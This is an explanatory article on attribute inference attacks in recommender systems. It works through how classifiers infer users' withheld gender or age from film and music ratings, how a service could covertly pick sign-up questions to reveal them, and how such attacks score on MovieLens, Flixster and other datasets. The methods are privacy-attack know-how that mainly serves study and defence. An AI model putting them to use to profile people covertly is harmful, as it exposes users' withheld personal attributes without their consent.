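# Inferring gender and age from users' ratings in recommender systems

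## What rating profiles are and what counts as inferring an attribute

A recommender system is software that suggests films, music, books or other items to people based on what they and others have already chosen. Services that run one collect ratings and viewing records, and many also invite users to state facts such as gender and age, which some users leave blank. An attribute inference attack means predicting the missing fact from the data the user did disclose. The attacker usually trains a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on users who stated the fact, then applies it to the ratings of users who did not. Researchers have studied the attack on film ratings since at least 2012, when the BlurMe study inferred users' gender. Security researchers call it an "attack" even when the service itself makes the inference.

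### The user-item matrix

The inference starts from a user-item matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds the rating that the user gave the item, or is blank if there is none. A user's row is their rating profile, which shows which items they rated and how. The invented matrix below has five users and five films, with ratings from one to five stars.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
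|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | | 4 | | 2 |
| User 2 | | 4 | | 5 | |
| User 3 | 4 | | 5 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 2 | 5 | | 4 | |
| User 5 | 5 | | | 2 | |

Suppose users 1 and 3 gave their gender as female when they signed up, users 2 and 4 gave theirs as male, and user 5 skipped the question. The matrix has no column for those answers, but *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data* (Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson, 2021) describes gender as implicit in each profile, because a classifier can predict it from the row.

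Real matrices are far larger and mostly blank. Many of the experiments use the *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), which GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, compiled from its film recommendation site, MovieLens. It has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and 1,000,209 ratings, so about 4.5% of the cells are filled. Every user rated at least 20 films.

Star ratings, reviews and likes are explicit feedback because the user deliberately gives an opinion. Implicit feedback is a record that someone watched, played or bought an item. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems usually take implicit feedback as a sign of liking, whereas a rating can also express dislike. Researchers often turn ratings into implicit feedback by choosing a cutoff. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022), a study of user attributes in recommendation,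 counts a MovieLens rating of three stars or more as relevant and anything lower as not relevant. Under that rule, user 5's five stars for film A become a 1, and the two stars for film D become a 0, the same value as a film the user never rated.

Most recommenders learn from such a matrix by collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of people with similar records. Users 1, 3 and 5 all liked film A, and users 1 and 3 also liked film C, so a recommender would probably suggest film C to user 5. It needs no information about the film or the people beyond their ratings.

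### The attack step by step

The resemblance that leads a recommender to film C also links user 5 to two users who both said they were women. An attacker exploits such links systematically. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, describe a recipe that most of the research follows:

1. Collect labelled users, people whose ratings and gender (or age) the attacker knows, for instance because they show both on a public profile.
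2. Turn each profile into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per item. The entry is the rating if the user rated the item and 0 otherwise, so user 5 becomes (5, 0, 0, 2, 0).
3. Train a classifier on the labelled vectors. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each item a weight, adds up the weights for a user's profile and turns the sum into a probability. Random forests and neural networks also work.
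4. Apply the classifier to the vectors of users who kept the attribute back. For each of them it returns one of the possible values, such as "male" or "female".

An attacker can infer age the same way after dividing it into ranges. MovieLens users picked their age range from a fixed list, and researchers often merge these ranges further. For example, *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) uses three age groups.

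Experiments can only imitate step 4 because checking a guess requires the true answer. Researchers therefore hide the labels of some users who did disclose them. Slokom and colleagues divide their labelled users into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They concede that this makes their attack somewhat stronger than a real one, because a real attacker might not have training data from the same source as the target's profile. *MovieLens 1M* includes only users who provided some demographic information, according to its file description on IEEE DataPort. If people who refused to give any rate films differently, tests on MovieLens cannot detect the difference.

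### Who the attacker can be

Inferring gender or age requires the target users' ratings and a set of users labelled with those attributes. Attackers differ mainly in how they obtain each.

The service itself is in the best position to infer these attributes. It holds the whole rating matrix and the gender or age of everyone who gave it at sign-up, so it can train a classifier on those users and apply it to the rest. It need not have planned this when it collected the data. Slokom and colleagues describe "mission creep", in which a company changes its strategy or is bought, and data gathered for recommendations ends up serving a different purpose. A new owner may inherit the sign-up answers along with the ratings.

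A thief who breaches the platform may get all of that or only the ratings, in which case the thief needs labels from elsewhere. Slokom and colleagues assume an attacker who already has a trained gender classifier, or the data to train one, and then obtains the full matrix.

Roy and colleagues point out that an outsider with no access to the platform can crawl a site's public posts and produce a dataset that the service never released. Such a dataset covers only users who rate publicly, and its labels come only from those who also state their gender or age. Roy and colleagues list advertisers, banks, insurers and cybercriminals among those who might want to infer these attributes, and Jia and Gong mention data brokers. Some attackers do not see the ratings and instead infer attributes from a user's recommendation list, or from the numbers a trained recommender uses to represent that user.

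The remedy depends on the type of attacker. Encrypting the stored matrix can stop a thief, but it does not prevent mission creep, because the company can decrypt its own data. It also does not protect ratings that are already public.

### Re-identification and membership inference

Two other attacks on recommender data are easy to confuse with attribute inference. The first is re-identification, which means finding out which person a supposedly anonymous record belongs to. The best-known case involves data from the Netflix Prize, a contest that the film-rental company announced in October 2006, offering a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. Netflix published 100,480,507 dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names.

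Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, measured how much an outsider would need to know about a Netflix subscriber to find that person's row in the data. Eight ratings were enough to identify 99% of the records uniquely, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. They then searched the Netflix data for a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, using those users' public ratings, and found two matches. The best candidate scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up in one match and 15 in the other. They could not independently confirm either match, and they presented the exercise as a proof of concept that does not estimate what share of IMDb users the method would find.

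An attacker can infer a user's attributes without knowing the user's name. Slokom and colleagues set aside whether an attacker can recover identities and ask only whether the attacker can assign a gender to each user number. Removing names, the protection Netflix relied on, therefore does not prevent attribute inference. Identifying one subscriber out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, while inferring an attribute with two values takes at most one.

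Re-identifying a user can lead to inferring their attributes. After matching a row to an IMDb user, Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred that person's political leanings from strong opinions about films such as *Fahrenheit 9/11*. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective written a decade later, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) treated inferring sensitive facts from innocuous data as a privacy risk in its own right. They cited scholars who find the power to influence behaviour troubling even if nobody links the data to a real identity.

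The Netflix Prize data contained no gender or age, so anyone running the four-step recipe on it would have needed labels from elsewhere. Netflix planned a second contest that would have supplied renters' ages, genders and ZIP codes, but cancelled it in March 2010 after a lawsuit and privacy concerns at the US Federal Trade Commission.

Membership inference asks whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks recommenders that use both a person's history and attributes such as age. The attacker requests two lists of recommendations, one in the normal way and one based on the attributes alone. If the normal list is closer to the person's history than to the attributes-only list, the attacker concludes that the history was in the training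 data. This attacker already knows the attributes that an attribute inference attacker tries to infer.

The survey *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that some papers call attribute inference "model inversion" and others merge it with "property inference". The survey uses "property inference" only for inferring facts about a whole training set, such as its ratio of men to women.

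### Measuring success

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of users the classifier gets right. Accuracy alone can mislead because the groups are rarely the same size. MovieLens 1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so labeling every user male, without looking at the ratings, is right for 71.7% of them. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. An attack with 80% accuracy is therefore only about 8 points better than guessing, and reduces the number of wrong answers from 1,709 to 1,208.

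Even then, accuracy doesn't show how the errors are split between groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group, so with two groups, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table applies both measures to such a program and to two hypothetical attacks on MovieLens 1M.

| | Men correct (of 4,331) | Women correct (of 1,709) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
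|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 4,331 | 0 | 71.7% | 50% |
| Attack that favours "male" | 4,114 | 718 | 80% | 68.5% |
| Attack equally good on both | 3,465 | 1,367 | 80% | 80% |

The two attacks have the same accuracy, yet one of them misses most of the women.

The baseline also differs between datasets. In the data that Slokom and colleagues use from the film site Flixster, 62% of users are women, so the best constant guess is "female". In their data from the music service LastFM, 57% are men. An accuracy of 70% would be below the baseline on MovieLens and 13 points above it on LastFM. With three age groups, the majority baseline is the share of the largest group, and a constant guess has a balanced accuracy of 33%.

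Accuracy and balanced accuracy both depend on a cutoff. A logistic regression gives each user a probability of being male, and someone has to choose how high that probability must be to label the user male. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a single cutoff. The curve plots the share of men correctly labeled male against the share of women wrongly labeled male, for every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counted as half. Always answering "male" gives everyone the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

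On MovieLens 1M, Slokom and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.87 with logistic regression, meaning that in about 87 of every 100 pairs of one man and one woman, the man got the higher score. AUC does not depend on the ratio of men to women, which makes it easier to compare across datasets, but an attacker cannot tell from it how many users a particular cutoff would misclassify. Roy and colleagues treat any AUC above 0.5 as evidence that a classifier can tell the groups apart, but a small excess can arise by chance. The result of Slokom and colleagues, for example, varied by about 0.02 between their ten test rounds. An attacker who notices that an AUC is well below 0.5 can reverse every answer, so an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one of 0.8.

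All of these measures compare the classifier's answers with what users entered on a form. MovieLens users gave their details voluntarily and nobody checked them, so a "correct" answer is one that matches what the user reported. Nearly all studies treat gender as binary because their datasets do. MovieLens records it as M or F, and the Flixster and LastFM data also have two values. A classifier trained on such labels will classify every user as male or female, including people who are neither.

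## Theory: how ratings add up to evidence about gender or age

Both men and women watch most films, so a single rating is weak evidence of a user's gender. An attack therefore combines many ratings. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, is the correct way to combine them. It applies both to which films a user rated and to the scores they gave.

### Evidence from the list of films

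Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the user is a woman before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the user is a woman divided by its probability if the user is a man.

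Suppose that 30% of women and 15% of men rate each of ten films, and that a user has rated four of the ten. Each rated film has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.15 = 2 in favour of female. Each unrated film has a ratio of 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82, which is slight evidence for male. If people of the same gender choose each film independently of the others, the ratios multiply:

2⁴ × (0.70/0.85)⁶ ≈ 16 × 0.312 ≈ 5.0

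The evidence therefore favours female by about 5 to 1. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the user would have an 83% probability of being female. MovieLens 1M has 1,709 women and 4,331 men, so the prior odds of female are 1,709/4,331 ≈ 0.395. The posterior odds are 5.0 × 0.395 ≈ 1.97, and the probability is 1.97/2.97, or about 66%.

| Films rated, of ten | Likelihood ratio for female | Probability of female, equal groups | Probability of female, MovieLens 1M |
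|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 46% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 67% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 83% | 66% |
| 5 | 12 | 92% | 83% |
| 6 | 29 | 97% | 92% |

A user who rated three of the films is probably a woman if there are equal numbers of men and women, but probably a man on MovieLens, because many more men use the site.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each rated film then adds 0.69 to the log odds of female, and each unrated film subtracts 0.19, which gives about 1.6 for the user who rated four films. Logistic regression also adds up one weight per film, but it learns the weights from whole profiles.

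Small differences also accumulate in this sum. In this example, one film moves the log odds in the right direction by an average of only 0.07 for a woman and 0.06 for a man, and by chance it often moves them in the wrong direction. The average gap between men and women grows in proportion to the number of films, but the random scatter grows only with its square root. Ten such films give an AUC of 0.79, and a hundred would give one above 0.99.

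Real profiles do not reach that level. Slokom and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.87 on MovieLens 1M, which suggests that most films separate men from women by much less than a factor of two or that the films' audiences overlap. More data still helps. Junqué de Fortuny, Martens and Provost built predictive models from sparse records of behaviour in nine applications and found that accuracy kept improving in small steps even at very large scale, according to their abstract in the Living Library's *Predictive Modeling with Big Data*.

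### Films that share an audience

The multiplication is valid only if ratings of different films are independent within each gender. A classifier that assumes this is called naive Bayes. The assumption is wrong for films, because someone who rated the first film in a series is more likely than others of the same gender to have rated the sequel.

Suppose the ten films are five films and their sequels, and anyone who rates one film in a pair also rates the other. The user who rated four films has then rated two of the five pairs, so the correct likelihood ratio is 2² × (0.70/0.85)³ ≈ 2.2. Naive Bayes counts each pair twice, which squares the ratio to about 5.0. With the MovieLens prior, the correct probability that the user is female is 47%, but naive Bayes gives 66%, so the double counting changes the prediction from male to female.

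*Over Confidence in Naive Bayes* (2017) gives the general case as an exercise. If every feature appears twice and the classes have equal priors, the classifier becomes more confident without any new information. The predicted class stays the same, but with unequal priors the duplication can change it too, as it does here.

Overconfidence distorts users' predicted probabilities more than their ranking. If every film appeared twice in the data with identical ratings, the evidence for every user would double, but their order, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. Real overlap between films is uneven, so the classifier overcounts the evidence from a user who has rated a whole series compared with a user of varied tastes, which can change the ranking. Even so, *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviewed evidence and explanations for naive Bayes's reputation for working well although its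 independence assumption is typically false. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) reported an AUC of 0.77 on MovieLens 1M for a naive Bayes classifier that used only which films a user had rated.

In *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014) use the same independence assumption to describe which items people rate. Each group has its own probability of rating each item, and an analyst can estimate those probabilities from users who disclosed their group. They stress that people in their film datasets do not rate items independently.

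### The type-bias model of scores

The list of films leaves out the scores. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, built a classifier from the scores by extending matrix factorization, a standard recommendation method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Their model of a rating is:

r = u · v + z + ε

- r is the user's rating of the item.
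- u is the user's list of factors, and v is the item's list. Bhagat and colleagues used 20 numbers in each. The product u · v multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the user's tastes match the item's character.
- z is the type bias. "Type" is their word for the private attribute, such as gender, and each item has one z for each type. A film might have z = 3.8 for men and 3.2 for women.
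- ε is noise, a random error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ₀².

The model also assumes that the factors in u are normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance σᵤ² for both types. Since u averages zero, z is the average rating that the model predicts for each type. The classifier uses half the gap between the two z values. Ioannidis and colleagues, who used an equivalent model, estimated this directly as half the difference between the two groups' average ratings of an item.

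The recommender fits the model to its labelled users by choosing the u, v and z that minimize the squared errors in the known ratings plus a penalty on large factors.

### The factor-based classifier

When a new user rates some items without stating a type, the recommender has v and z for each item but not the user's u. Bhagat and colleagues infer the type with a method they call the factor-based classifier. Let type + be men and type − be women, and let r be the list of the user's ratings.

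| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z₊, z₋ | The biases of the rated items for men and for women |
| δ | Half the gap, (z₊ − z₋)/2, for each item |
| r̄ | The rating minus the midpoint of the two biases, r − (z₊ + z₋)/2 |
| V | A table with one row per rated item, holding that item's factors |
| λ | σ₀²/σᵤ², the variance of the noise relative to that of users' tastes |
| I | The identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
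| M | I − V(λI + VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which allows for the user's unknown tastes |

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns change places, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix. The derivation has four steps.

1. Average over the unknown tastes. For a man, the ratings then follow a normal distribution centred on z₊, and for a woman one centred on z₋. Both have the covariance matrix σ₀²I + σᵤ²VVᵀ, which records how much the ratings vary and how far they vary together.
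2. Invert that matrix. By a standard identity, the inverse is M/σ₀².
3. Apply Bayes' rule. The log of the likelihood ratio is 1/(2σ₀²) times the difference between two squared distances, (r − z₋)ᵀM(r − z₋) − (r − z₊)ᵀM(r − z₊). The user is more likely to be a man if the ratings lie closer to the men's averages.
4. Substitute r − z₊ = r̄ − δ and r − z₋ = r̄ + δ. The terms in r̄ᵀMr̄ and δᵀMδ cancel and leave 4δᵀMr̄.

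The result is:

log odds of male = (2/σ₀²) δᵀMr̄ + log(prior odds of male)

With equal priors the last term is zero, and the classifier predicts "male" whenever δᵀMr̄ is positive, which is the rule that Bhagat and colleagues prove. For unequal priors they print the condition δᵀMr̄ + log(prior odds) ≥ 0, which is correct only if σ₀² = 2, because the prior term should be multiplied by σ₀²/2. For example, with σ₀² = 1 and the MovieLens prior, whose log odds are 0.93 for male, a user with δᵀMr̄ = −0.7 has log odds of −1.4 + 0.93 = −0.47 and is probably a woman. The printed condition gives −0.7 + 0.93 = +0.23, so it predicts "male". The error does not affect AUC, because adding the same constant to every user's score leaves their order unchanged.

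As an example, suppose that σ₀² = 1 and M = I, which ignores differences in taste, and that a user has rated three films.

| | Men's average | Women's average | δ | User's rating | r̄ | δ × r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film P | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Film Q | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Film R | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 0.40, so the log odds of male are 2 × 0.40 = 0.8, a probability of 69%. The squared distance from the ratings to the men's averages is 0.84 and to the women's is 2.44, and half the difference is also 0.8. Adding 0.93 for the MovieLens prior gives log odds of 1.73, a probability of 85%.

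All three films are evidence that the user is male, including film Q, which the user rated half a star below the midpoint and which women like slightly more than men do. The size of a film's contribution depends on how far the user's rating is from the midpoint and on how much men and women differ in liking the film. A rating at the midpoint contributes nothing, however large that difference is.

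Evidence from scores adds up in the same way as evidence from choices of films. Suppose men's and women's average ratings differ by 0.2 stars on every film, with M = I and a noise variance of 1. One rating then gives an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Ten ratings give 0.67, and a hundred give 0.92.

### How the classifier allows for taste

M corrects for overlap between films, which naive Bayes cannot do. Suppose two films are of the same kind, each described by a single factor with value 1, and let λ = 1 and σ₀² = 1. Men rate both films 0.6 stars higher than women do, so δ = 0.3 for each, and a user rates both one star above the midpoint. With M = I, the log odds of male would be 1.2, or 77% with equal priors. The correct M has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, and gives log odds of 0.4, or 60%. The user might be a man or a woman who likes that sort of film, and the second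 high rating does little to distinguish between the two. However many such films the user rated this way, the probability would not exceed 65%.

The correction works differently if the films' biases point in opposite directions. Suppose women rate the second film 0.6 stars higher than men do, and the user rates it one star below its midpoint. A liking for that kind of film would raise both ratings, so it cannot explain one high rating and one low one. M then does not reduce the evidence, and the log odds remain at 1.2.

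The assumption about the spread of tastes matters most when ratings are few. Ioannidis and colleagues describe a simpler attack without this assumption. It fits the user's factors twice, once for each possible type, and picks the type with the smaller error. With 20 factors and 20 or fewer ratings, both fits can usually match the ratings exactly, so the errors don't distinguish the types. The classifier of Bhagat and colleagues avoids this problem because λ penalises unusual tastes. They tested values of λ and chose those with the best AUC, which on MovieLens were 100 for gender and 200 for age. The larger λ is, the closer M comes to the identity matrix and the less the classifier adjusts for taste.

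For any fixed set of items, the rule is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for separating two groups whose measurements have different averages but the same covariance. Ordinary discriminant analysis would need labelled users who had all rated the same items, and there would rarely be enough of them. This rule instead gets v and z for every item from one matrix factorization, so the recommender can build a classifier for whatever items a new user has rated. For an attribute with several values, such as age groups, it can compare the types two at a time and choose the one that wins every comparison.

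### Choosing what to ask

Recommendation services often ask new users to rate a few items, because they cannot recommend much to someone with no history. Bhagat and colleagues point out that the service chooses these items, and can pick ones whose ratings reveal an attribute the user withheld, while the user sees an ordinary sign-up questionnaire. The service's aim is to infer the attribute confidently with as few questions as possible, before the user notices.

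Their simplest method, MaxGap, sorts all items by the absolute value of δ, and the recommender asks about them in that order. The recommender can prepare the list in advance.

Their other method chooses each question by the error it is likely to leave. After each answer, the recommender does the following:

1. For every item not yet asked about, it works out the probability of each possible rating, given the user's ratings so far.
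2. For each possible rating, it computes the probability that the classifier would then pick the wrong type.
3. It averages those error probabilities and asks about the item with the lowest average.
4. It stops when the classifier's confidence passes a chosen threshold.

The method is greedy, meaning it looks for the best next question without planning the whole series. Bhagat and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average in step 3, so the recommender does not have to approximate it.

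The two methods differ when films overlap. Suppose, as before, that the films have the same single factor, and that the first question was about a film with δ = 0.3. With equal priors, the expected error after that answer is 41.6%. The recommender can now ask about another film with δ = 0.3 or one with δ = −0.2. MaxGap picks the film with δ = 0.3 because its gap is larger, and the expected error falls to 40.3%. The greedy method picks the film with δ = −0.2, which lowers the expected error to 36.1% because comparing the two answers helps to separate gender from taste.

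Under Bhagat and colleagues' own model, the user's answers do not affect which film is best to ask about next, although they describe the greedy method as active, because it takes those answers into account, and MaxGap as passive. Given the earlier ratings, the model predicts a new rating with the same spread for men and women. The distance between the two predicted averages depends on the items' biases and factors but not on the user's scores. The best film to ask about is therefore the one with the largest distance relative to its spread, whatever the current odds. With two types, the recommender could work out the greedy order in advance too, and the answers would determine only when to stop. The greedy method's advantage over MaxGap comes from allowing for overlap, which helps to explain why a fixed list can come close to the greedy method.

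### The fast update

The greedy method has to compute a new M for every candidate item after every answer. Doing so from scratch takes a number of multiplications that grows with the cube of the problem's size. Bhagat and colleagues reduce the work by updating what they already have. Write S for the matrix λI + VᵀV. Asking about one more item with factors v only adds vvᵀ to S, and a standard result called the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

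new S⁻¹ = S⁻¹ − (S⁻¹vvᵀS⁻¹)/(1 + vᵀS⁻¹v)

The new M follows from this by adding a correction to the old M and attaching one row and one column. The formula for the expected error also needs the determinant of S, which the update multiplies by 1 + vᵀS⁻¹v. The published update has S instead of S⁻¹, but a case with one factor shows that the inverse is necessary. If λ = 1 and the user has rated one item with v = 1, then S = 2. A second such item makes S = 3, which is (1 + 1/2) × 2, whereas the published update would give 6.

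With k items rated and d factors, the update reduces the number of multiplications for each candidate from about kd² + k²d + d^2.8 to about k² + d². In practice, the direct method was slightly faster for the first few questions, and the update was at most 30% faster later on.

### Results after ten and twenty questions

Bhagat and colleagues tested the attack on five tasks: gender and age on MovieLens, gender on Flixster, and gender and political affiliation on Politics-and-TV, which contains 992 US users' ratings of 50 television shows. For age, they divided MovieLens users into those aged 18 to 35 and those aged 36 to 65. They simulated the questionnaire with existing ratings. For each test user, the program picked an item the user had already rated, treated the score as the user's answer, and updated the classifier. They simulated up to 100 questions per user on the film datasets and up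 to 50 on Politics-and-TV.

After ten questions, the greedy method classified users 3% to 20% more accurately than other ways of choosing questions, depending on the dataset. MaxGap was the best of the fixed or random orders on all five tasks at that point. It did about as well as the greedy method on MovieLens gender, where the type biases were the largest, and on political affiliation, where a few shows divided the parties sharply. It did worst on gender in Politics-and-TV, where the biases were the smallest.

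After 20 questions, the greedy method came reasonably close to the accuracy of attacks that use a person's full history, which can run to hundreds of ratings on MovieLens and Flixster. In the original version of the study, released in November 2013, Bhagat and colleagues made the stronger claim that its accuracy was close or even better. The comparison is loose in both versions because the average at each number of questions leaves out the many users who had not rated enough items, whereas the average for full histories covers all users.

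Bhagat and colleagues also ran the attack with logistic regression and with multinomial naive Bayes, which uses the scores. On MovieLens and Flixster, the factor-based classifier had a 10% to 30% higher AUC than these two when few questions were asked, but logistic regression did better with full histories. In the 2013 version, the other classifiers sometimes started at around 70% accuracy, roughly the majority baseline, and improved very slowly. They also assigned high confidence to wrong predictions.

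The rival classifiers probably do worse partly because of how they treat unrated items. Bhagat and colleagues trained them on full profiles, with a zero for every unrated item. There, a zero usually means that the user never chose to rate the film. After ten questions, nearly every zero means that the user has not yet been asked to rate the film. The factor-based classifier avoids this problem because it uses only the rated items.

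The two competing classifiers also used a cruder way of choosing questions, because neither has an exact formula for the expected error. For each candidate item, Bhagat and colleagues predicted a single rating and computed the error as if the user would give exactly that rating, which ignores the prediction's uncertainty. With this shortcut, the factor-based classifier nearly matched the exact method on Politics-and-TV but did much worse on the film datasets, where ratings are noisier.

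### Whether recommendations give the attack away

A recommender that chooses its questions to infer gender might learn less about the user's tastes, and poor recommendations could make the user suspicious. To measure any loss of accuracy, Bhagat and colleagues set aside ten ratings per user and predicted them after every ten questions. They compared the typical prediction error with the errors from two other question orders. One was random, and the other began with the items with the most divided ratings, an order that earlier research had found useful for getting to know new users.

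The greedy method's error was almost identical to that of the random order on every dataset, and similar to that of the purpose-built order, which sometimes did better during roughly the first five questions. MaxGap was visibly worse only for gender on Politics-and-TV. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that users would find it hard to detect the hidden purpose. A user sees only one set of recommendations and has nothing to compare it with, so even a moderate loss of quality would probably go unnoticed.

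No real people answered the questionnaire, so the simulation does not show whether they would notice the questions. A run of films with strongly male or female audiences might look odd to someone trying to hide their gender. The simulated users had also seen every film the program asked about, because it could choose only among films they had rated. Real users would often have to answer that they had not seen a film, so the recommender would need more questions to collect the same number of ratings.

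### What the classifier leaves out

The factor-based classifier takes the set of rated items as given and draws its evidence only from the scores. A man who has rated 30 war films gets no credit for having chosen them. To include the choice, Bayes' rule needs one more term:

log odds of male = log(prior odds) + evidence from which items the user rated + (2/σ₀²) δᵀMr̄

To combine the two worked examples, suppose the user who scored films P, Q and R also rated four of the ten films that women are twice as likely to rate. The choice of films contributes −1.61 to the log odds that the user is male, the scores contribute +0.80 and the MovieLens prior contributes +0.93. The total is 0.12, which corresponds to a 53% probability that the user is male. Without the choice of films, the probability would be 85%.

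The missing term can be the larger one, since the choice of items matters more than the scores in experiments that separate the two sources of evidence. Ioannidis and colleagues found the same limit when they tested a defense. Removing the type bias from film ratings blocked only the attack that ignores which items a user rated, and three other attacks still worked.

People's choices of what to watch can also distort the scores. If men who expect to dislike a romance avoid it, the men who rate it are those most likely to enjoy it. The gap between men's and women's average scores will then be smaller than if everyone had watched the film, so the scores will give the classifier less information about gender.

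When the recommender chooses the questions, the list of items depends on its choices as well as the user's habits, so ignoring the list loses less information. The user's habits then show in which films they say they have not seen. In the ten-film example, each "not seen" would multiply the odds that the user is female by 0.82 and each "seen" would double them, before the user scored any film. The classifier of Bhagat and colleagues has no term for either answer.

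## Experiments on rating data with known gender and age

By Bayes' rule, many weak clues can add up to a confident guess about a user's gender or age. The confidence depends on how much ratings differ between men and women, or between younger and older people. Researchers measure these differences on public datasets in which users stated their gender or age.

### The datasets

Each percentage in the table is the share of the larger group, which is also the majority baseline.

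| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Attributes and larger group | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 films | 1,000,209 | Gender: 72% men. Age, in two groups: 57% | Optional form at sign-up |
| Flixster, all users | 1,002,796 | 66,730 films | 16,392,155 | Gender: 53% men | User profiles |
| Flixster, frequent raters | 26,000 | 9,921 films | 5.6 million | Gender: 63% women | User profiles |
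| Politics-and-TV | 992 | 50 television shows | 29,900 | Gender: 64% women. Party: 62% Democrats | Came with the ratings |
| Last.fm-360K, after processing | 130,046 | 11,835 music items | 6,450,050 listening records | Gender; age, in three groups | User profiles |
| LibimSeTi | 135,359 | 168,791 dating profiles | 17,359,346 | Gender: 55% men | User profiles |

The counts for MovieLens, the full Flixster data and LibimSeTi, a Czech dating site, come from Strucks's master's thesis, *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks* (2019). The counts for Politics-and-TV and the smaller version of Flixster come from Bhagat and colleagues, as do the age and party ratios. The Last.fm counts come from *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

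Roy and colleagues infer gender from Yahoo!Movie, a set of film ratings that Yahoo released to researchers. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers age from Book-Crossing, a set of book ratings.

The matrices differ greatly in how full they are. The average Politics-and-TV user rated 30 of the 50 shows (60%), while the average MovieLens user rated 4.5% of the films. A classifier can learn less from which items a user rated when the matrix is fuller, because more users have rated the same items.

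Researchers also change a dataset when they prepare it. Bhagat and colleagues kept only Flixster users with at least 20 ratings, and films with ratings from at least 20 users. This left under 3% of the users but about a third of the ratings. The remaining users had rated 215 films on average, compared with 16 for all Flixster users. The majority went from 53% men to 63% women, so always guessing the majority gender means guessing male on the full dataset and female on the filtered one.

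The items in LibimSeTi are dating profiles. Most users presumably rate the profiles of people they might want to date, so the gender of those profiles is a strong hint of the user's own. Success on LibimSeTi is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on film or music ratings. Strucks lacked the computing power to use all of LibimSeTi or Flixster, and drew a random sample of 400 users from each.

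### BlurMe

In *BlurMe*, the founding study, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) set out to show that a recommender could infer users' gender from ratings alone, given a fairly small number of users who had disclosed theirs. They also designed a way to hide a user's gender by adding ratings to the profile.

The experiments used MovieLens 1M and coded unrated films as 0. Logistic regression multiplies each entry by the film's weight, so an unrated film adds nothing, and a five-star rating adds five times as much as a one-star rating, in the same direction. If a film's weight points to "male", even a one-star rating counts as evidence that the user is a man. The classifier therefore learns mainly who rates a film, and cannot directly learn that men rate it high while women rate it low.

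Weinsberg and colleagues compared logistic regression with three other classifiers, using ten-fold cross-validation (the same ten-part test that Slokom and colleagues used):

- Bernoulli naive Bayes uses only whether the user rated each film.
- Multinomial naive Bayes treats a rating of five stars as if the user had picked the film five times.
- A support vector machine, or SVM, looks for the boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin.

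The AUCs ranged from 0.81 for Bernoulli naive Bayes to 0.86 for the SVM. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.85 and labelled 80.2% of users correctly, 8.5 percentage points more than always guessing "male" would.

### The 2019 re-implementation

Strucks and colleagues did not have BlurMe's code, so they wrote their own version and ran the same four classifiers on the same dataset. Their AUCs were lower than BlurMe's for every classifier.

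| Classifier | AUC, BlurMe | AUC, 2019 | Men correct, 2019 | Women correct, 2019 | Accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 0.81 | 0.77 | 48% | 83% | 58% |
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 0.84 | 0.81 | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| SVM | 0.86 | 0.79 | 82% | 57% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.81 | 83% | 60% | 76% |

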